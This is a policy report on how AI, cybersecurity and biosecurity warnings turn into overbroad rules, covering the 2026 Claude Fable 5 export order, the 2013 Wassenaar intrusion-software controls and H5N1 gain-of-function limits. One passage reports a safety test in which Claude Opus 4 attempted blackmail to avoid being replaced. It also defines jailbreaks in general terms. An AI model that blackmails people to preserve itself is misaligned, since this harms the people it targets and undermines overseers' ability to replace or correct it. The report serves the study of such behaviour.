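# How Safety Researchers' Warnings Become Bans and Blunt Restrictions

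## What a capability warning says and what a blunt restriction does

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government was reacting to one narrow method of getting round Fable 5's protections. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's conduct.

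The order follows an older pattern. Researchers who test AI models, pathogens or hacking tools usually report a specific danger under specific conditions. Governments can act only through legal instruments, and the one they choose often covers far more than the researchers found, or covers something else. A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that pose no danger and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that do, and many rules are both. A *blunt restriction* is a rule that is badly over-inclusive, badly under-inclusive or both, relative to the danger that prompted it. The problem is greatest with *dual-use* tools and knowledge, which can protect or harm. A program that finds security holes, for example, is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who closes them.

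### What the tests measure

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025. The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

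Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that the model answers alone. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. In a human uplift study, people work on a task. *Uplift* is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have, and the *baseline* is what they can do without the model. The same model could show large or small uplift depending on the baseline. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's policy compares it with a world that has no generative AI.

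In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a result together with its conditions. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

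This result would be easy to oversimplify in either direction. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, so "AI gave novices no help" would be a misleading summary. "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would also mislead, because it relies on a later pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no improvement. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their numbers as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better-trained users might do more.

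McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such qualifiers into a reporting standard of 28 items for chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer who follows it states:

- which attacker the test has in view, and which ability that attacker lacks
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active
- how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability
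- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is
- how people perform on the same questions, or why no such comparison exists.

They also want developers to say what a score would prove. In one of their sample texts, an invented developer gives a model a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which undergraduate novices score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and a reason to test further. Many published warnings rest on weak evidence of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) records that several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a sensible reason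 for precaution, but it does not show that the models would give such help.

The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter, and a *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak can be *narrow*, unlocking one behaviour, or *universal*, unlocking a whole class of them. Tests with safeguards on show how the product behaves for most customers. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only those tests can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Tests with safeguards off matter most for an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because users can strip its safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall it.

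### From finding to rule

A finding usually passes from the researcher into a summary, then to journalists or company executives, then to an official, and finally into a legal text. A 2025 case lets readers compare the early versions of a finding, though it led to no restriction.

In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical document about the new model. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and that the engineer was having an affair. The testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and designed the scenario so that its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values. Anthropic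 wrote that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns did not amount to "a major new risk".

When somebody shortens a passage like this, they cut the circumstances first. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) gives the behaviour without the set-up, although the article describes the fictional emails. Axios also reported that Anthropic had put the model on Level 3 of its four-level scale, meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". Anthropic itself said that it applied the level "as a precautionary measure", and repeated the phrase in the system card for Claude Opus 4.1.

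Less than a month after the release, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that plans for models approaching an intolerable level of risk must include refusing release. Its list of worrying behaviour included "readily taking actions like planning terrorist attacks when prompted". Anthropic had written those words about early candidate versions, and believed that further training had largely mitigated the problem. Newman and colleagues did report that Anthropic saw no major new risk and that the dangers had mostly stayed inside test environments. Their main argument, that companies should not be the sole judges of their own products, also does not depend on the blackmail test. But an official who read only the list would think the finished product plans terrorist attacks on request.

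Research on health news suggests that much of the loss happens early, in text that the researchers' own institutions write. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compared journal articles from British universities with the press releases and news stories about them. When the press release turned a correlation into a stronger causal claim than the article contained, 82% of the news stories also overstated it, compared with 16% when the press release was accurate. Exaggerated releases got no more coverage than accurate ones. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the errors, and the pattern did not hold for advice to readers. Still, the gap is large enough to make the summary a sensible place to look for the loss.

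Word of mouth seems to preserve alarm better than facts. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which volunteers read articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, and passed on what they knew in chains of up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. Negative statements survived better than positive ones, and people shifted the message towards their own opinions. Unlike the volunteers, officials have documents and advisers, so the experiment probably exaggerates what happens inside a ministry. *The social amplification of risk framework*, an overview of this field, allows that retelling can also weaken a warning, which may leave a real danger without any rule.

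The last step, from official to legal text, removes detail for a different reason. A rule has to name something an inspector can check, such as a person's nationality, a list of organisms or an amount of computing. This is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that the rule uses in place of the danger itself. The legal text will leave out who the test subjects were, what the model was compared with and how sure the researchers felt, unless a drafter finds a way to include them. Officials can also leave out their reasons. By Anthropic's account, the June 2026 letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

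### What each instrument can reach

The choice of instrument fixes much of a rule's error before anyone drafts the details.

| Instrument | What it can target | What it cannot target |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A whole product or activity | Harmful uses alone, when harmless uses share the same tool |
| Funding pause | Work that the government pays for | The same work on private or foreign money |
| Licence | A named project, product or recipient, case by case | Activity outside the licensing category |
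| Export control | Who receives something, by country or nationality | Misuse by the country's own citizens at home |
| Threshold | Everything above a chosen number | Danger below the number |
| Reporting duty | Information that developers hold | A dangerous release, unless another power comes with it |
| Voluntary vetting | A particular model, before release | A developer who declines to take part |

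An *export control* requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. US law also covers transfers inside the country, through the *deemed export*. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, asks applicants in its guidelines for the foreign person's full name, address, résumé and passport. These requirements all concern the recipient, so export controls suit a secret that a rival state wants but fit poorly with a flaw that any user could exploit.

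Export controls have the advantage of speed. Before any formal policy change, the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for specific items even if no rule covered them before (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). But this treats companies unevenly, since the requirement applies only to the firm that received the letter and the items appear on no public list.

Thresholds vary in how directly they measure danger. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for developers to define levels of risk by what a model can do. Other rules use the computing power spent on training, which is far easier to check but a weaker indicator of danger. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds.

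### Measuring bluntness

A blunt restriction can catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 AI systems exist and 10 of them are dangerous. The government cannot tell which ones, so it restricts every system that scores above a threshold on some proxy for danger. The rule covers 40 systems, of which 8 are dangerous. It needlessly restricts 32 harmless systems, four-fifths of those it covers, and misses 2 of the 10 dangerous ones.

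The government can move the cut-off. The figures for the two alternatives are invented as well.

| Cut-off | Systems covered | Dangerous ones covered | Harmless ones caught | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Original | 40 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| Lower | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off frees 22 harmless systems but also 3 dangerous ones. Lowering it catches the last 2 dangerous systems but also another 28 harmless ones. As long as the proxy ranks systems imperfectly, a government that moves the cut-off to reduce one error will tend to increase the other. It needs a better measurement to reduce both. A direct test of capability might cover 12 systems, 9 of them dangerous, and so catch 3 harmless systems and miss 1 dangerous one.

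The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to impose a needless restriction. Moving from the higher cut-off to the original one is worthwhile if a miss is more than about seven times as bad (22 ÷ 3). Moving on to the lower one is worthwhile only if a miss is more than fourteen times as bad (28 ÷ 2). Somebody who expects a miss to mean a pandemic will accept the bluntest rule in the table, but somebody who expects a modest rise in computer crime will not. Much disagreement about blunt restrictions is over how bad a miss would be, so better counting would not end it. The figures also leave out the *chilling effect*, in which people abandon lawful and useful activity for fear of a rule, sometimes even with systems the rule doesn't cover.

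Policymakers who act before the evidence is conclusive may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A blunt rule is easier to defend as a stopgap while researchers build a better test, provided that someone later replaces the rule.

### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow come from cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI, and the same questions apply to each.

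1. **What did the researchers find?** The answer includes the conditions: the people, the task, the baseline, the safeguards and the uncertainty.
2. **What did decision-makers hear?** Private briefings leave few traces, so the evidence here is often a speech, a press report or the recital of reasons in an order.
3. **What did the rule restrict?** The text of the instrument matters more than its announced purpose.
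4. **What followed?** Harm to legitimate work is usually easier to document than an attack that never came, and the absence of a disaster does not prove that the rule prevented one.
5. **Did anyone correct the rule?** Corrections can take years, or, as with Fable 5, less than three weeks: the Commerce Department had lifted its controls by June 30, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

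## Warnings about spyware and the 2013 export controls on intrusion software

The 2013 controls grew out of research on commercial spyware, which companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies for secretly monitoring computers and phones. After the Arab Spring of 2011, news reports showed that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region that were accused of serious human-rights violations. Much of the technical evidence came from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

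### What the researchers found

In April and May 2012, pro-democracy activists in Bahrain received emails with attachments that looked like photographs. Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) found that opening one installed a program that took screenshots, logged keystrokes, copied passwords and recorded Skype calls. The program sent what it collected to an internet address belonging to Bahrain's main telecommunications company. Text in the infected computer's memory included the name "finspy", and the program was disguised in the same way as another sample, which contacted a web address registered to Gamma International, the seller of the FinFisher range of spyware. The researchers wrote only that they "suspect" the program was FinSpy, part of that range, and invited Gamma to explain if they were wrong. Gamma replied that somebody had stolen an old demonstration copy.

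The following March, the group published the results of a two-month scan of the internet for servers that answered in FinSpy's distinctive way. Citizen Lab's *You Only Click Twice* (2013) lists 36 such servers in 19 countries, which brought the number of countries found across all scans to 25. One copy of the spyware used photographs of an Ethiopian opposition group as bait and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The researchers warned that finding a server in a country does not prove that the country's government uses FinFisher, since anyone can rent space from a commercial host. The list included Canada, Germany and the United States, so the total should not be read as a count of governments that spy on dissidents. Citizen Lab also linked an attack on a dissident in the United Arab Emirates to malware from the Italian company Hacking Team, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource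 Centre's *For Their Eyes Only*.

Leaked FinFisher files later supported the suspicion about Bahrain. The Intercept (2014) reported in August that the files included Bahraini administrators' logs of their installations.

The finding concerned a few companies selling complete surveillance products to abusive governments. At least some politicians understood it that way. In September 2012 the German foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, called for an EU-wide ban on exporting such software to totalitarian states. Britain had already told Gamma that it needed a licence to send one version of FinSpy outside the EU. Negotiators lost this narrow focus later, when they had to describe the products in a list of goods.

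### The December 2013 text

The British and French governments took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has coordinated export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods since 1996 and had 41 member countries at the time. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, and each then writes the controls into its own law. They cannot veto one another's exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Israel and China are not members.

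In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list: equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a network, and a set of items related to "intrusion software". Almost all the later trouble came from the intrusion software items.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense at Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) reproduces and analyzes the definition of intrusion software. To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's "protective countermeasures". It must also extract or alter data, change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside, or do both. A note exempts debuggers and a few other common tools.

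Having defined intrusion software, the negotiators did not control it. They controlled what people use to make it and run it.

| Item | Status under the 2013 text |
|---|---|
| Intrusion software itself, such as the spyware on a victim's phone | No licence needed |
| Systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Licence needed |
| Software specially designed to develop or produce those systems | Licence needed |
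| "Technology", meaning know-how and technical data, for developing intrusion software | Licence needed |

Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains why the drafters did not control malware itself, based on what officials involved in the drafting told the campaign group. Such a control would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sending one another samples. The drafters instead targeted the whole system that FinFisher's customers bought for creating spyware, planting it and sending it commands.

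### Why the wording still reached research

Security researchers look for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use. To confirm that a flaw is dangerous, they often write an *exploit*, code that uses it. A working exploit typically gets past a protective countermeasure and makes a program follow outside instructions, so it meets the definition of intrusion software. The export controls cover much of the work around an exploit, though not the exploit itself.

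Software contains far more bugs than anyone can fix at once, so researchers have built programs that generate exploits automatically to show which bugs matter most. These programs exist for the "generation" of intrusion software, which is what the 2013 controls cover. Bratus and colleagues make a similar case about Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and rewrites parts of a running program. Engineers use it to patch and debug software, and malware authors use it too. Most countries had no definition of "specially designed", as Privacy International conceded, so a company could not know in advance whether an official would be lenient and decide that a tool like Detours was not specially designed for intrusion.

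Vulnerability reports fell under the entry on technology, which applies directly to know-how for developing intrusion software, without the intermediate step that protects malware samples. A researcher who explains to a foreign company how to break into its product is sending such know-how abroad. On a literal reading, Wassenaar's exemption for information in the public domain made the problem worse. The burden fell on *coordinated disclosure*, in which researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before the public, while somebody who published the same details for everyone, criminals included, might need no licence.

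Incident response raised the same difficulty under time pressure. When an attack spreads across borders, responders share the attackers' tools, including the software that controls infected machines. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, argued in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licence paperwork could have held up the response to the WannaCry worm of 2017 for days or weeks. She inferred this from the wording of the controls. Although most members had put the controls into national law by then, she named no response that the paperwork had delayed.

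Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, because spyware has to send the victim's data to somebody. They meant software that transmits data it did not create, and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user. This target is closer to the harm Citizen Lab had documented. The control would also have needed careful exceptions, and they used several pages to show that web advertising and phone apps would stay legal.

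### The drafters' defence

The people who wrote the text maintained that they had meant to control only sales of products like FinFisher. Experts involved in the negotiations told contributors to Just Security, a law and policy site, that they did not want to control exploits or other code that security researchers legitimately use. Privacy International heard that the controls would not cover vulnerability reports or exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. It added that Britain was investing £860 million in cybersecurity over five years and was unlikely to cripple the industry on purpose. The structure of the text supports this account, since it leaves malware samples uncontrolled, which negotiators indifferent to research would have had little reason to do.

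Contributors to Just Security accepted that the drafters meant well but objected to the controls. They asked whether a security auditor's intrusion tool really differs from the program that installs it. If engineers cannot distinguish the two, customs officers will decide case by case.

*Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), a post by a researcher living in Switzerland, explains why the good intentions behind the controls gave little reassurance. The researcher sometimes carried working exploits across borders to study them with colleagues, and feared that any such trip might now break the law. The post describes an imaginary country, Elbonia, where intelligence officers tell a young researcher named Bob that he has been exporting exploits illegally. They offer to permit his future exports if they can use each exploit for three months before he reports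 it. The post gives no example of a real government doing this under the new controls, but the incentive is plausible. If researchers face legal risk for sending an exploit abroad and none for giving it to their own government, more flaws will stay unfixed.

Governments had used export licences to restrict software before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and from 1993 to 1996 the FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for exporting munitions without a licence. Bratus and colleagues partly blame these controls for the internet's main protocols maturing without encryption at their core. According to the Swiss-based researcher, remnants of that period's weakened "export-grade" encryption still endangered millions of systems in 2015.

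### The US proposal of 2015

The EU adopted the new controls fairly quickly. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft of the controls in the Federal Register on May 20, 2015. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), settled several of the open questions against researchers. It stated that the controls covered penetration-testing products, which simulate attacks on a network to find its weak points, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

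Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would apply. The bureau would by default deny a licence for any item that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities (using flaws unknown to the software's maker) or "rootkit" capabilities (hiding an intruder's presence). It could demand source code from applicants. Hinck (2018) points out in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that, because of the deemed-export doctrine, a company might also have needed a licence for its staff to show an exploit to a foreign colleague in its American office.

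The bureau limited the damage by asking for public comments, even though the law let it skip this step because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs. It asked, among other things, whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

The Federal Register's website gives the number of comments as 264, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote of "almost 300". The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups. Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not describe the intended products correctly in technical terms. Many objected to the licensing burden on transactions that improve security, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. The objectors included digital-rights groups as well as security companies such as Symantec and FireEye. Privacy International, which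 had pressed for limits on spyware sales, told the bureau that it shared the concern about research.

The control on internet-monitoring equipment drew far fewer comments. It applied only to products that performed every function on a list, whereas the intrusion-software entries described techniques that both attackers and defenders use.

The chilling effect began before any US rule was in force. In the CyberScoop article *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said that uncertainty about the 2013 text had caused "self-censorship" among researchers, even in the United States. Her account suggests that some researchers held back useful work, but she did not estimate how much.

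### Four years to repair the text, eight to write a US rule

The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent agency, dropped the proposal later in 2015. It could have redrafted the American rule alone, but much of the overreach came from the wording shared by Wassenaar members. In a March 2016 letter, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed. She also promised not to implement the 2013 version, according to Learn Export Compliance.

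Every member had to agree to any change, and nearly all of them had already passed the controls into law. From June 2016 the American delegation brought two outside specialists, including Moussouris, who later compared the June 2026 order to the Wassenaar episode in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The first attempt to change the controls failed in December 2016. By Moussouris's account, definitions took up nine-tenths of the work, and delegates disagreed even on whether "technology" included software. She and her colleagues wanted exemptions based on a user's purpose, which arms-control officials dislike because a dishonest exporter can claim a good purpose. Detailed examples from real incidents eventually persuaded the officials.

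In December 2017 the members agreed on three main changes:

- The software and equipment entries now cover "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The technology entries no longer apply to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Products that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

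The definition of intrusion software did not change. Bill Wright, Symantec's director of government affairs, called the changes a big step forward but still complained of the definition's "vast over-breadth". The new notes do not expressly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, and some governments appear to use the controls to regulate the more advanced ones. The omission may be deliberate, since a buyer can turn certain testing tools into weapons.

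The United States finally published its own rule on October 21, 2021, to take effect the following January. It included a licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes the most heavily sanctioned countries and most government buyers in a longer list of countries of concern. It also excludes private buyers in some of those countries, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. An exporter cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

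This is much closer to the original warning, because it depends on who is buying and what they will do, but it is also more complex. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would be useful for only a small share of exports. The bureau expected little disruption. It calculated that 120 of the 980 shipments companies made in 2020 in related, already controlled categories would have needed a licence under the new terms. It had no shipment figures for the new categories.

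Correcting the international text took four years from its adoption, and the United States went almost eight years without a working rule.

### Did the controls reduce the spyware trade?

In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Maletta (2025) conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of surveillance tools. The benefits they list are mainly government powers and records. Governments have agreed on which tools pose the greatest risks. Officials learn from licence applications who is selling what to whom, and can then refuse a sale or attach conditions. Prosecutors can charge a company that exports without permission.

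None of this shows how many sales the controls prevented, and outsiders can hardly count them because very few states publish detailed figures on dual-use licences. Bromley and Maletta name Britain and Switzerland as the main exceptions, and of the two, only Switzerland's figures show refusals for spyware and similar tools.

The industry has survived. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies in 18 countries that were making spyware in August 2025, though without a matching count from 2013, it is unclear whether the trade has grown or shrunk. More than half of the companies are in India, Israel and Italy. Israel, with 11, is outside Wassenaar, and Korzak (2025) reports in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that its own controls on intrusion software are looser than the 2013 text. Companies elsewhere can move to a country with easier rules. Italy, with nine, has been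 a member throughout, so how strict its controls are depends on the officials who grant the licences.

Export controls also do little to stop governments from buying spyware to use at home. In 2021 a journalistic investigation, the Pegasus Project, revealed that several EU governments had apparently used products from the Israeli company NSO Group without triggering any export controls. A committee of the European Parliament concluded in 2023 that some had used NSO's Pegasus spyware in breach of EU law.

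The evidence suggests that the controls let governments see and sometimes stop sales that had previously needed no permission, but did not end the spyware trade or the abuse. The broad wording adopted in 2013 is partly to blame for these limited results. Korzak finds that the American dispute sidelined human-rights concerns for several years and left the United States and Europe with different rules, which limited or delayed what the controls could achieve.

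The United States has since added other measures, including financial sanctions on spyware companies and visa restrictions on people in the business. Officials can sanction a particular company after researchers have documented misuse, without first defining intrusion software.

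## Warnings about engineered bird flu and the limits on gain-of-function research

Citizen Lab cautiously described the spyware it found, and the negotiators who wrote the export controls went well beyond its findings. The dispute over engineered bird flu, by contrast, began when a scientist who had made one of the viruses announced it in alarming terms. The scientist later tried to calm the alarm.

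By early 2012, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had destroyed poultry flocks across Asia. Doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases, probably in people who had caught it directly from birds, but more than half of those people died. The virus rarely passed from person to person, and health officials feared that a mutation would change that. Two teams funded by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases tested whether a mutation could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

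Their experiments are examples of *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The term covers much ordinary biology, but the policy dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this ambiguity complicated American policy and public debate for a decade.

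### What the ferret studies showed

Each team produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that the conference newspaper quoted him as saying the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus". In November he told the journal *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Some news outlets went further, with The New York Times writing of a "doomsday virus" and ABC News reporting that airborne infection had killed all 40 of the exposed animals.

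The data Fouchier presented in Washington on February 29, 2012 were less frightening than his earlier remarks in Malta. His team had infected four ferrets, and the virus spread through the air to three of the four in neighbouring cages. When the team infected two more, both of their neighbours caught it. But ferrets that caught the virus through the air produced it more slowly, and in much smaller amounts, than ferrets with seasonal flu do. Fouchier now concluded that the virus did not yet spread like a seasonal or pandemic strain. *Science* asked him to explain the difference, but he did not reply.

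The virus was also less lethal than the news reports had suggested. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air became severely ill. Of eight that the researchers infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died, although very high doses in the lungs did kill. Kawaoka had disclosed in January that his own virus was not lethal to ferrets, as CIDRAP's *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012) reports. (CIDRAP is an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.)

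Both the alarm and the reassurance rested on very few animals. If three of four exposed ferrets catch a virus, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of spread runs from about 20% to 99%. If none of eight infected ferrets dies, the true death rate could still be as high as 37%. Results in ferrets may also not apply to people. Fouchier suggested that earlier seasonal flu infections would protect most people from severe H5N1, as they had protected ferrets in another experiment. Michael Osterholm, an American public health researcher, replied that nothing beyond the animal model supported this and that plenty of real-life data contradicted it.

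The studies showed for the first time that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Nobody knew how well either virus would spread among people or how many it would kill.

### The biosecurity board's advice and its reversal

Before the papers came out, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board advises on legitimate biological research that could be misused. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. The main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the danger of misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and wild bird monitoring. The risk of accidents in other laboratories repeating the work was a secondary concern.

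The board could only advise, but the journals and both teams agreed to comply. Its proposal was also fairly narrow, since it affected two papers and did not restrict the research itself. The board's chair said the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of experts, mainly influenza researchers. They concluded that removing the details made no sense, for scientific and practical reasons. Some of them also recommended that the two teams clarify their papers and that the American board review them again. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other.

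Exaggerated news reports do not explain the first vote very well, because the board's members had read the draft papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that funded both studies, said the clarifications were "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about making the old data clear. After Fouchier's talk in Washington, *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all seven said that what they had heard did not, at first sight, change their views. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, pointed out that the virus now spread between mammals and could combine with others in unpredictable ways, a worry that did not depend on the disputed claims about lethality.

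### From a voluntary moratorium to federal rules

The advice on publication left open whether anyone should do such experiments at all. Since 2012, researchers and the US government have answered that question in eight ways. The federal measures apply mainly to research the government funds.

| Measure | Research covered | Who decides on a project |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium, January 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The researchers who signed it |
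| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The funding agency |
| H5N1 framework, February 2013 | Making H5N1 transmissible through the air between mammals | The Department of Health and Human Services |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | Heads of funding agencies, for urgent waivers only |
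| Review framework, December 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The Department of Health and Human Services |
| Dual-use and pandemic pathogen policy, May 2024 | A wider range of dual-use work, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Funding agencies, with a higher-level review for the riskiest work |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" work on any infectious agent or toxin | Funding agencies, under the order |
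| Policy of July 2026 | Work with any biological agent that leads to one of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society | The funding agency, after advice from an independent body |

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced the moratorium in January 2012. They defended their work as safe and important but agreed to stop it for 60 days so that others could debate it. They later extended the pause, then ended it a year after announcing it. The moratorium covered one virus and one property, so it matched the finding closely. It did not bind laboratories that had not signed.

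The dual-use policy of March 2012 matched the finding less well. Epstein calls it broader and shallower than the problem. It covered dangers far removed from pandemic flu, yet it applied the same standard to research that could start a pandemic as to research with much smaller risks. It would have covered the ferret studies if the government had adopted it before the teams applied for funding.

The 2013 framework was more precise. It allowed the Department of Health and Human Services to approve an H5N1 project only if it met seven conditions. Among other things, the research question had to matter greatly to public health, there had to be no safer way to answer it, and the researchers had to be able to manage the risks of accident and misuse. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. If a virus would never arise outside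 a laboratory, an escape is the main way it could hurt anyone, and learning to fight it brings little benefit.

But the framework covered only the viruses it named. In early 2013 Chinese health authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, which was not included. The department added it in August. A rule that names individual viruses will always need such updates, and they may come too late.

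### The 2014 pause

The next restriction followed a series of accidents. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which run some of the country's leading biological laboratories, reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated samples and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. They also reported that vials of smallpox virus had been found that should have been disposed of decades earlier.

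None of these incidents involved an engineered pandemic virus. The government ordered safety reviews, which addressed the lapses directly. But on October 17, 2014, the White House also stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. An agency head could let a project proceed if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", since necessary research that could wait did not qualify.

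The link between the accidents and the pause is indirect but reasonable. If the best-equipped laboratories in the country could mislay smallpox, a similar mistake could happen with a transmissible form of H5N1, and it might be catastrophic. But the accidents did not show how often laboratories working on engineered flu made mistakes, or whether the work was worth doing.

### Two groups of scientists disagree about the risk

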